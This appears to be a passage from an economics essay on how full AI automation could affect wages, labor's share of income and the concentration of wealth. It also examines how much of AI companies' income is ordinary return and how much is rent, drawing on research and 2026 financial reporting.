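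A "stable" labor share could also be well below today's level. For the most plausible elasticities, Bond and Kremens can only rule out a long-run share below about 8.5% to 18%. They also assume that some tasks always remain for people, although ever fewer. If the economy became fully automated by a particular date, labor would lose the protection that those last tasks provide.

If labor's share did fall to zero in their model, workers would still consume more and work less every year, but they would fall behind the owners. A government that wanted to narrow the gap could either slow automation or tax capital to fund a basic income for everyone. If σ is again 0.5 and the government wants workers to receive 20% of national income, the tax would leave owners 80% of the highest possible return on their capital. Slowing automation would leave them only 64%, which discourages investment more. Workers'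 consumption therefore grows faster with the basic income, whatever the target share.

Bond and Kremens's calculation compares only consumption and gives no weight to security. Workers whom employers need can strike or quit, while people who live on a basic income depend on the government to keep paying it. A slower but more secure income might be worth having.

### Comparative advantage

Even if robots did everything better than people, people could still find something useful to do. Suppose a robot can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write 2 reports or cook 1 meal. A robot that cooks a meal gives up 10 reports, but a person who cooks one gives up only 2, so both sides gain if the robots write and the people cook. Economists call this comparative advantage. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell accepts this argument and writes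 that full automation raises wages in the simplest models, just as Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people in it.

However, gains from trade don't guarantee a living wage. Suppose anyone can rent a robot for $1 an hour, and as a result a meal sells for 10 cents and a report for 1 cent. A person who cooks one meal an hour earns 10 cents. That buys ten reports, five times as many as she could write herself in that hour. But it might not buy a place to sleep if robot factories and data centers have bid up the price of land.

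A worker might not find a job at all. Patel expects future firms to organize production around AIs that think and exchange information thousands of times faster than people do. A human in such a process could delay everything or spoil the product, so a firm might not want her even if she worked for free. Trammell agrees, and points out that the same problem now protects human workers, since an AI that does nine tenths of a job slightly worse than a person may not be worth using.

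We can also infer little about labor's share of income from comparative advantage. Italians earn good wages, but the rest of the world earns far more in total because it has far more people. Similarly, if robots greatly outnumbered humans, the robots' owners could collect nearly all income.

### Paying for human involvement

Some work is valuable partly because a person does it. A robot could perform a song perfectly and still disappoint an audience that had come to hear a human singer. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, calls this part of the economy the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* He includes nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters as well as artists. A doctor's job could also belong to this sector if AI did all the tests and paperwork, as long as patients would pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person.

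Imas expects AI to shift spending toward such work. When machines make ordinary goods cheap, people have money left over, and as they get richer they want different things. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat at least as much, because people spent their extra income on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites research that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the difference is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Starbucks has recently hired more baristas per store, after its attempt to automate its cafés went badly.

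Imas also has experimental evidence. In his study with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that the experimenters would exclude some other participants from getting it. The exclusions were random and participants were anonymous, so nobody could show off. With Graelin Mandel, Imas then asked people to bid on art prints. Bids for human-made art were 44% higher when only one copy existed than when there were many, compared with 21% higher for AI-generated art. Imas thinks people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, even when they know there is only one copy.

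It is hard to know how far to trust this result. In the interview with Patel, Imas described the experiment differently and said that the number of copies made no difference for AI art. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson had 654 people read the beginning of a short story. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Art is also a favorable case for Imas because buyers often care who made a picture, which is rarely true of services such as processing insurance claims.

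Imas accepts that labor's share of income may shrink and argues only that it will not fall to zero, at least in rich countries. Nearly 50 million Americans already work in the fields he has in mind. But if workers kept, say, a tenth of national income, owners of capital would receive the other nine tenths. And if most of the workers' tenth went to a few star performers, as Trammell warns, the average worker would be no better off than if labor's share had disappeared.

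### New goods that machines can make

Trammell doubts that human services will keep labor's share high. To explain why, he uses a formula for people's satisfaction:

*N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods, *L* is the quantity of human services, and *e* is a constant, about 2.72. *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, no matter how many of them people have. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings.

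Let *L* be 1. If *K* and *N* are both 10, about 9% of spending goes to human services. If machines then produce ten times as much but *N* stays at 10, people have more machine-made goods than they can use, and 99% of spending goes to human services. This is an extreme form of what Imas predicts. But if inventors also find new products that raise *N* to 100, only 1% goes to human services.

Trammell thinks *N* will keep rising. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers still earn almost none of the world's income, because other people invented cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Many people love it and nobody else may sell it, but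 competitors kept inventing other drinks. With advanced AI, machines could also invent new products.

Research on the United States by the economist Joachim Hubmer supports his view. As Imas argues, richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on goods that take a lot of labor to produce. But labor's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because firms' new uses of capital have outpaced the shift in spending toward those goods.

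People may also spend a growing part of their budgets on other things that stay scarce, such as land, minerals, beaches and patented products. Contests such as wars and lawsuits could also take a growing part, because each side wants more resources than the other, however much the other has. None of these dominates the economy today. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, but human performance doesn't start from a larger share. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1%, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

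Time is also scarce. Going to a concert means giving up other entertainment that evening, so if machines offer something far better, people might skip the concert even if it were free. Trammell says some riders would already choose a driverless Waymo over a free ride with a human driver.

Imas answers that machines replaced craftsmen in the past because most households were poor and needed cheap shirts and chairs. Once everyone can afford those, he expects people to want handmade versions again. This could well happen for a few decades in rich countries. His argument is weaker over longer periods, since people today are already far richer than the Mongolians of the year 1000. Trammell acknowledges that he may be wrong, because people still pay more to watch humans play chess than computers, even though computers play much better.

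### Jobs data so far

The newest figures show no general loss of work. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count doesn't include jobs that companies stop filling.

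Young workers may be having more trouble finding work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. In the August 2026 revision, which uses data through June, the gap was 19%. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay had barely adjusted. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

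Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień* reports that, from November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The 19% gap therefore does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of the jobs in the more exposed occupations. Some young people may have chosen different careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They ruled out a few other explanations, including higher interest rates and remote work, but they do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

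European studies disagree. A German study by the ifo Institute, reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since late 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment grew by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that firms had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

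Eurofound, a European Union agency, studied all 27 member countries and found no disproportionate effect on young people. Infobae reports that the hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell by a similar proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%. Among newly hired young people, the share entering occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025. Eurofound grouped jobs by how much workers actually use AI, whereas ifo grouped them by how much AI could do, which may explain part of the disagreement.

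In the United States, occupations more exposed to AI have grown faster than others. Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) compares 2017 to 2019 with 2023 to 2026. Employment grew about 9% in the most exposed occupations and shrank about 3% in the least exposed, and nearly all of the growth went to men. Much of this growth may have happened before companies started using AI, so it is weak evidence that AI creates jobs.

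Employment figures can also miss a loss of income. Imas told Patel that when telephone companies replaced operators with automatic switches between 1920 and 1940, most operators found other work, but at lower pay. Labor's share of income would show whether owners are gaining at workers' expense, but economists disagree even about its past. For 2019, before generative AI, *Resolving the automation paradox* gives an American labor share of 58.4%, while Bond and Kremens use 59.7%. Imas cites research that finds the share has not fallen under consistent accounting rules.

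Today's jobs data also can't show what would happen after full automation. Imas and Trammell would both expect plenty of work as long as AI needs people for some tasks, so low unemployment now is consistent with both of their views. Researchers could get better evidence by offering customers the same medical visit or lesson with and without a human, and measuring how much more they would pay for the human as prices fall and incomes rise. Imas says economists have almost no such data.

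## Who owns AI, and how their share of wealth could grow

If labor's share of income falls, a larger share goes to the owners of capital, and most Americans own little capital. Trammell and Patel reported in December 2025 that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, which helps explain why the Gini coefficient is so much higher for wealth (0.75) than for income (0.42).

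Ownership of public shares, the kind that anyone can buy on a stock exchange, is more unequal still. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. For 2023, Trammell and Patel give this breakdown of the public shares that American households own:

| Households | Share of all household stock |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

On these figures, an average household in the top 1% owns about 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the poorest half. The Gini coefficient would be 0.9 even if all households within each group owned the same amount. Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that, because holdings within the top 1% are probably very unequal too.

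Poorer families with some wealth often have much of it in a home. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house, because it isn't used to make robots or run data centers. Land could become valuable if robot factories and solar panels need it, but land is a small part of what most home buyers pay for. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price is for the building, which wears out, and for a location close to other people.

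Homeowners have done better than this in the past. Wossnig cites research by the economist Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and companies' markups. Trammell and Patel therefore predict a break with recent history.

Trammell and Patel expect the biggest gains to go to startups built around AI from the beginning. Few people can own these companies while they are growing fastest. When Trammell and Patel wrote, an American saving for retirement could not buy a direct stake in Elon Musk's company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. Ordinary savers had some indirect access because they could buy shares in Microsoft, which owned part of OpenAI. They can also buy in when a startup lists its shares, but by then the founders, early employees and private investors have collected the early gains.

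Private firms' share of American corporate capital outside finance also rose, from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology. Outsiders cannot easily judge what such technology is worth, and a company that explains it to them may reveal it to competitors. A large investor, however, can pay experts to investigate in private.

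### Why the gap could keep widening

Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to keep rising after full automation, because richer people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, they think inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

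Returns differ between investors partly because some investments have fixed costs. If investigating a startup costs $200,000, an investor with $1 million spends a fifth of it on the investigation, while an investor with $1 billion spends 0.02%. Piketty found that American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns on them between 1980 and 2010. AI might narrow this gap by making it cheaper to value companies or pool small savings, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap completely.

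In the past, capital accumulation has tended to limit itself. As owners added machines, each extra machine earned less and made the workers who used them more valuable. If machines can do all the work, extra machines stay useful, so owners can keep accumulating capital without lowering their own returns or raising anyone's wages.

New companies also break up old fortunes today. A founder with a good idea and no money can take customers from an established firm and keep much of the resulting wealth. If AI systems become the entrepreneurs, the gains from a new company will go to the owners of those systems and the investors who finance them, who are likely to be rich already.

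Inheritance would matter more for the same reason. Young people can now build wealth by saving part of their wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents owned and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending too quickly, because a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would gain too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

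How people invest also matters over long periods. Suppose a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An investor who stakes half of her money every time will lose about 3% of it per bet in the long run, even though the odds favor her. If she stakes a fifth, her money will grow by about 2% per bet. This is the fastest growth possible, and the rule for finding the stake that achieves it is called the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and roughly followed this rule.

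### How long it would take

Suppose one owner has 1% of all capital and earns 9% a year, while everyone else earns 7%, and they all reinvest everything. The owner starts with 1/99 as much as everyone else combined and has caught up with them after *t* years, when

(1.09 / 1.07)^*t* = 99

This takes about 248 years. If an automated economy grew much faster, with returns of 40% for the owner and 30% for everyone else, it would take about 62 years. Different saving habits have a similar effect when everyone earns the same return. The last two rows of this table assume that the owner reinvests all income and everyone else spends 30% of theirs:

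| | Owner's capital grows by | Everyone else's grows by | Years from 1% to half of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal returns, slow growth | 9% | 7% | 248 |
| Unequal returns, fast growth | 40% | 30% | 62 |
| Equal returns of 7% | 7% | 4.9% | 232 |
| Equal returns of 40% | 40% | 28% | 51 |

Fast growth shortens the process because the same habits produce a bigger gap every year. However, the first two rows assume the owner keeps the same advantage throughout, which is unlikely. The best opportunities are limited, and an owner with nearly half of all capital would have to put much of it into ordinary investments. A difference in saving could last longer because it doesn't depend on finding better investments than other people.

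Owners might also stop needing other people's money. Workers now help finance companies through pension funds and bank deposits. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point where savings from capital and AI income are enough to pay for further automation.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and further automation requires an investment of 20. Workers receive 60 and save 10% of it, while owners receive 40 and save 40% of it. Owners save 16, so they need 4 of the 6 that workers save. Now suppose automation raises owners' share of income to 55% but reduces output to 98. Owners then save about 21.6 and can pay for the whole investment themselves. Edhan and Hellman prove that automation can strengthen breakaway in this way even when it makes the economy less productive.

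This result comes from a model, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway. But it is relevant to who will be able to buy into AI companies. Trammell and Patel point out that firms accept the costs of listing their shares because a stock exchange lets them reach many more investors. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, few firms would list.

### Patient owners and frozen shares

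Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, reached a related conclusion without assuming that the rich earn higher returns. In his model, whoever controls resources today controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow, so patient owners, who invest everything, gain share from owners who spend part of their resources. Suppose two families each own half of all capital and earn 5% a year. If one reinvests all its income and the other reinvests only a fifth, the first will own 98% after a century. Once only patient owners have a significant share, their shares stop changing. Someone who then owns 1% of the world's resources will keep that 1% for as long as everyone stays patient.

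Christiano thought of the competitors as sets of values rather than as people. In this sense, a religious movement could keep its share of the world's resources for a thousand years, even though all its original members had died.

He called the model naive, because the real world has never worked this way. The most valuable resource has been people, whom nobody can own or fully control. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. An owner of 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of world income, because most income goes to workers, and governments take part of that 0.3% in taxes. Owners also die, and the managers who take over their fortunes have somewhat different aims.

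Christiano thought that machine intelligence could weaken all of these limits. Owners could design machines that shared their values, and an owner of 1% of the machines would receive 1% of the income from the machines' work. A machine could manage a fortune indefinitely, or make copies of itself to do so. He also thought that machines might win political representation and use it to resist redistribution. This last idea is much more speculative than the others, and designing a machine with exactly its owner's values may be harder than the model implies. Christiano considered the outcome plausible but "very far from certain".

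Christiano expects a different kind of inequality than Trammell and Patel do. In his model, a thousand equally patient owners could each keep a thousandth of the world's capital forever, while in Trammell and Patel's spiral the richest of them would slowly pull away from the rest.

### Automation and the return on wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, show how automation could increase top fortunes by raising the return on wealth. In many standard models, a higher return makes people save more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down to where it started. Moll and colleagues add what they call dissipation shocks, in which a household loses or spends all of its wealth and has to start again with only its wages. An heir might gamble away the family fortune, for example, or an investor might put everything into a product that becomes obsolete. Because wealth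 keeps disappearing, the return has to stay high enough for people to replace it:

*r* = *i* + *p* × *s* × *c*

Here *r* is the yearly return on wealth, *i* is people's impatience, *p* is the rate at which shocks arrive, *s* is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and *c* is capital's share of income after wear and tear. Suppose *i* is 5%, *p* is 4% and *s* is 2. If automation raises *c* from 20% to 40%, the return rises from 6.6% to 8.2%. Households that avoid a shock then build wealth faster, so the very rich move further ahead of the merely rich.

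In the simplest version of the model, the Gini coefficient for income among people with the same wage works out as

*c* / (2 − *c*)

This is 0.18 if capital receives 30% of income, 0.43 if it receives 60%, and 0.82 if it receives 90%. Moll and colleagues designed the model for the automation of routine jobs, so the 90% case goes beyond its intended use. The model still shows why random losses might not keep an automated society equal. A household that loses everything today can recover by saving from its wages, but it would have almost nothing to rebuild with if wages were only a small part of income.

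Moll and colleagues also compared a more detailed version of their model with American data. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on government bonds have fallen. When they simulated the automation of routine jobs since 1980, their measure of inequality among top incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75% of the increase that Piketty and two colleagues estimated from American data. With this rise, the richest 0.1% earn on average about 4.5 times as much as the richest 1%, up from 3.5 times.

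Automation may have contributed less than the simulation by Moll and colleagues implies. They set the amount of automation to match the whole fall in labor's share of income, but Rognlie's research suggests that housing and markups explain much of that fall. The mechanism could still matter in the future, even if its effect so far has been modest. In Wossnig's simulation of an economy after automation, the same mechanism produces large fortunes.

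### Whether wealth matters if people can consume enough

Many specialists in public finance think economists should measure inequality by consumption rather than by income or wealth, according to an Econlib article on Piketty's book. A billionaire who lives in an ordinary house and never spends his fortune, for example, consumes little more than his neighbors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the economist Tom Holden made a similar objection to Trammell and Patel. Holden argued that only consumption inequality matters and that taking capital from its owners reduces investment, so a government should tax consumption instead.

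Albrecht does not make this argument, and he measures inequality by capital's share of income. But he objects to taxing capital mainly because it would lower wages, and Mowshowitz infers that he cares mostly about how much workers can consume. An automated economy might do very well by that standard. Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging, even if other people owned galaxies.

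Trammell and Patel reply that a tax on consumption could equalize what people have left after tax, but would leave ownership just as unequal. How much this matters depends on what owners can do with wealth they don't consume. Buying a yacht counts as consumption and buying a newspaper counts as investment, but the newspaper could have far more effect on other people. Mowshowitz accepts this as the good argument against extreme wealth, since enough wealth "soon becomes power".

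Consumption therefore measures poverty better than wealth does, but wealth is a better guide to who might come to control other people. A society could eliminate poverty and still have dangerously concentrated ownership.

### What could break up large fortunes

Mowshowitz thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions as a matter of "basic math", but that they leave many of those assumptions unstated. They explicitly assume that AI replaces all labor, larger fortunes earn higher returns, the world is stable enough for wealth to pass down the generations, and governments do little to redistribute it. He thinks the conclusion also requires that humanity survives and prospers, that people rather than AIs own most capital and can make sensible decisions about it, and that the law protects property without limit.

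If each of these eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all eight would be only 17%. But they are not independent, since property is more likely to be safe in a stable world. Owners could also become dangerously powerful without all eight. For instance, they might use their wealth to seize control of a government within 20 years, whether or not their grandchildren could keep the money.

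Albrecht doubts that capital can keep accumulating fast enough to leave workers with nothing. Rapid progress makes AI more useful but makes existing equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a return of 3%, new hardware has to earn at least 33% a year to be worth buying. Owners would stop adding to their capital once the return fell below that. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80% instead of approaching 100%, which would leave workers with some income and a way to rebuild lost savings.

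Spending can also stop a fortune from outgrowing others. An owner who earns 9% a year while everyone else earns 7% loses the advantage by spending 2% of the fortune each year. With returns of 40% and 30%, the owner would have to spend 10%, or $10 billion a year from a fortune of $100 billion, which is hard to spend on personal comforts. If an heir spent four fifths of the fortune, it would take about 87 years to regain its size relative to others at the lower returns, but only 22 at the higher ones.

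Philanthropy divides control only if the donor gives control away. If an owner gives shares to millions of people, the recipients can sell or vote them as they like, but if the shares go into a foundation, a few trustees may control them for generations. In an economy with annual returns of 40%, a foundation that spent 5% of its assets each year would still grow by 35%.

The longer an owner takes to build up a share of capital, the more likely bad luck is to wipe it out first. An owner with a 1% chance of losing everything each year has an 8% chance of lasting the 248 years needed to reach half of all capital in the slow economy, and a 54% chance of lasting the 62 years needed in the fast one. Faster growth therefore reduces the risk that a war, a crash or a foolish heir will destroy the fortune before then, unless it also makes such events more frequent.

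Governments can take fortunes away. Property rights have often failed to survive great upheavals, and Mowshowitz expects voters to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they still control the government. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should be easier in an automated democracy, because the economy would no longer need high pay to encourage hard work. But confiscation does not necessarily spread ownership more widely. If a government seized the AI companies and kept them, it would be their only owner and would also control an army.

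## Whether a few companies will capture the gains

Even if nearly all income went to owners of capital, those owners could be millions of savers with shares in data centers or a few dozen people who hold most of one company. How concentrated the gains are depends largely on how much of the income from AI is an ordinary return on machines and how much is AI rent, the extra income an owner earns because it has no equal rivals.

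### Ordinary returns and AI rent

Suppose two AI services each earn $100 billion a year for their owners. For each service, a million investors own equal shares of the data centers and ten founders own equal shares of the model. The first service uses a lot of hardware and has close rivals, so $90 billion is an ordinary return on the data centers and $10 billion is rent on the model. Each investor receives $90,000 and each founder $1 billion. The second service needs less hardware and has no close rival, so half the income goes to the owners of the data centers and half to the owners of the model. Each investor receives $50,000 and each founder $5 billion. Capital's share of national income is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell how much of the gains goes to a few people.

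If competitors matched the second model, they would undercut its price until little of the rent was left, and customers would keep the difference. The ordinary return would survive, because nobody would build data centers without it. But if many companies had good models and only one made suitable chips, the chipmaker could raise its prices and collect the rent instead.

People who buy shares in an AI company today may not receive its rent either. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, although it had made an operating loss in the previous quarter. Investors who want 8% a year on that sum need profits of $88 billion a year, and more if the profits come later. If Anthropic eventually earns just enough to give them this ordinary return, the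 rent will have gone to earlier shareholders.

### What favors a few large companies

A model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy, so a company's average cost per task falls as it sells more. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each task costs $1 in computing. A company that sells 10 billion tasks has an average cost of $2 per task, while a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the customers has an average of $11. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still make a profit. Both have to pay for training again whenever a better model makes theirs obsolete.

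Computing power is scarce too. Anthropic told investors that customer demand consistently exceeded its capacity, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). In the third quarter it relied on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly half due before December 2030. A startup whose backers won't support such commitments has to pay the higher short-term price or do without the capacity.

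The largest technology companies can build their own data centers. In its latest quarter, the chipmaker Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to the biggest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Few other companies could spend on this scale. The building boom has pushed even Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026).

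A company with more customers sees more of the tasks its model fails at. It can train its next model on those tasks, which may attract still more customers. So far this advantage has not been decisive. OpenAI had a head start in collecting such data because it released ChatGPT in 2022, yet Anthropic reported more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

### What keeps rivals in the market

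No company has a secure lead in model quality. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that one early tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 would not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he was impressed by how well it operated a computer. Users received Google's Neon model well when it came out in late November.

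Three leading companies are still very few, but they may be enough to keep prices down. Large customers are well placed to make them compete for business. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over a year, and together they provided 74% of its revenue. A business that spends that much can afford to test several models and switch.

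Open-weight models also limit rents, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The best are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). If open models take six months to match a new ability, the company that introduced it can collect rent on it for about six months.

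Even a short lead could be lucrative, because a bank or a law firm in a dispute may pay a great deal for the best model. Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights. Anyone who runs an open model still has to pay for computing, so open models do little to reduce hardware owners' income.

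Rivals can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that some of Anthropic's revenue may come from developers who are copying its models in this way, and that Anthropic has not disclosed how much. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. If it succeeds, it could lose some sales now but keep its lead for longer.

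OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic, according to Jin's Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Even so, Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. This was partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. Google's Neon was also gaining customers.

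Low prices may not last, since a company may accept losses in the hope of outlasting its rivals. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion of cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, its cash would last almost three years. OpenAI could raise its prices afterward only if customers had no better alternative.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

Anthropic spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's figures. About 58 cents went to computing and infrastructure, and another 45 cents went to salaries and all other costs, including about 12 cents of charges for a program that matches donations. As Sacra notes, the computing bill covers more than answering customers' requests, so the 42 cents left after computing and infrastructure is not Anthropic's profit margin on a typical task.

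Cloud providers use their part of the dollar to pay for buildings, electricity and chips. How much they keep is hard to work out, because companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also use their data centers for many other services. Suppose half of the 58 cents, or 29 cents, eventually pays for Nvidia chips. Nvidia's operating profit was 67 cents per dollar of sales in its latest quarter, so it would keep about 19 of the 29 cents.

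| Company | Revenue in latest quarter | Costs per dollar of revenue | Operating result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $0.33 | $0.67 profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $1.03 | $0.03 loss |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $2.09 | $1.09 loss |

OpenAI's figures are adjusted, which usually means they leave out some costs. Anthropic's adjusted result was a profit of 15 cents per dollar. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have also counted revenue differently in the past. The difference can be large. According to Axios (October 2026), a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

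If any company is collecting large rents from AI today, it is Nvidia, the leading chipmaker. Its operating profit was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI spent more than twice what its customers paid, and investors subsidized those customers by covering the rest.

Part of Nvidia's profit rewards years of risky research, so not all of it is rent. But competition has not yet reduced its margins. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in a year when its revenue doubled. This may change, because Google and Broadcom design chips together and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) has signed large deals with AI companies.

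Nvidia's customers are becoming more varied. According to Tom's Hardware, smaller AI clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion of its data center products in the quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71%. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, and the latest increase was mainly for memory chips. These contracts could leave less memory for competing chipmakers, but they would become a heavy burden for Nvidia if demand fell.

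Stock prices suggest that investors expect a few companies to do very well. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that seven technology companies make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. But investors have been wrong about such things before. If all the cloud companies build too many data centers, they will have to compete for customers, and much of the benefit will go to people who use AI, just as much of the benefit of railroads went to their customers.

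### The capital singularity and collective bargaining

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI could concentrate capital even if many people had access to equally good systems. The argument starts from the problem that information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Competition pushes its price toward zero, so the people who produce it need some protection to earn a living. Producers have relied on copyright, secrecy, government funding, and the difficulty outsiders had in extracting everything useful from what was published.

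AI removes that last protection. Suppose a university publishes research that contains clues to a better battery. Today a rival might need years to find them, but soon anyone's AI might find them in an afternoon. If everyone can understand the same research, the advantage goes to whoever has the most capital to act on it, such as a company that can spend $5 billion on a factory.

Larger pools of capital would therefore earn higher returns, and companies would gain by merging. Investors might conclude that they could earn the most by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. In the extreme case, very few actors, or even a single one, would hold most financial, informational and market power, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity".

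An essay on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its scenario, everyone gives their savings to equally capable AI agents with instructions to earn the highest return. Some agents grow faster by luck and use their profits to enter the next most profitable market or merge with the companies already there. AI-managed firms would not become harder to run as they grew, so nothing would stop the fastest-growing one from eventually owning everything worth owning.

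The essay leaves out the price the winner must pay for the businesses it buys. Suppose a business earns $10 million a year and similar investments return 10%. An owner with a capable AI adviser will not sell it for less than $100 million, and a buyer who pays that much earns 10%, the same as everyone else. Buying more businesses makes the buyer larger but not richer, unless they earn more together than apart. Vincent and colleagues suggest they might, because a company that owned many businesses could use a secret discovery in all of them. They support this with reasoning rather than data, and they acknowledge that research has not settled whether larger pools of capital earn more.

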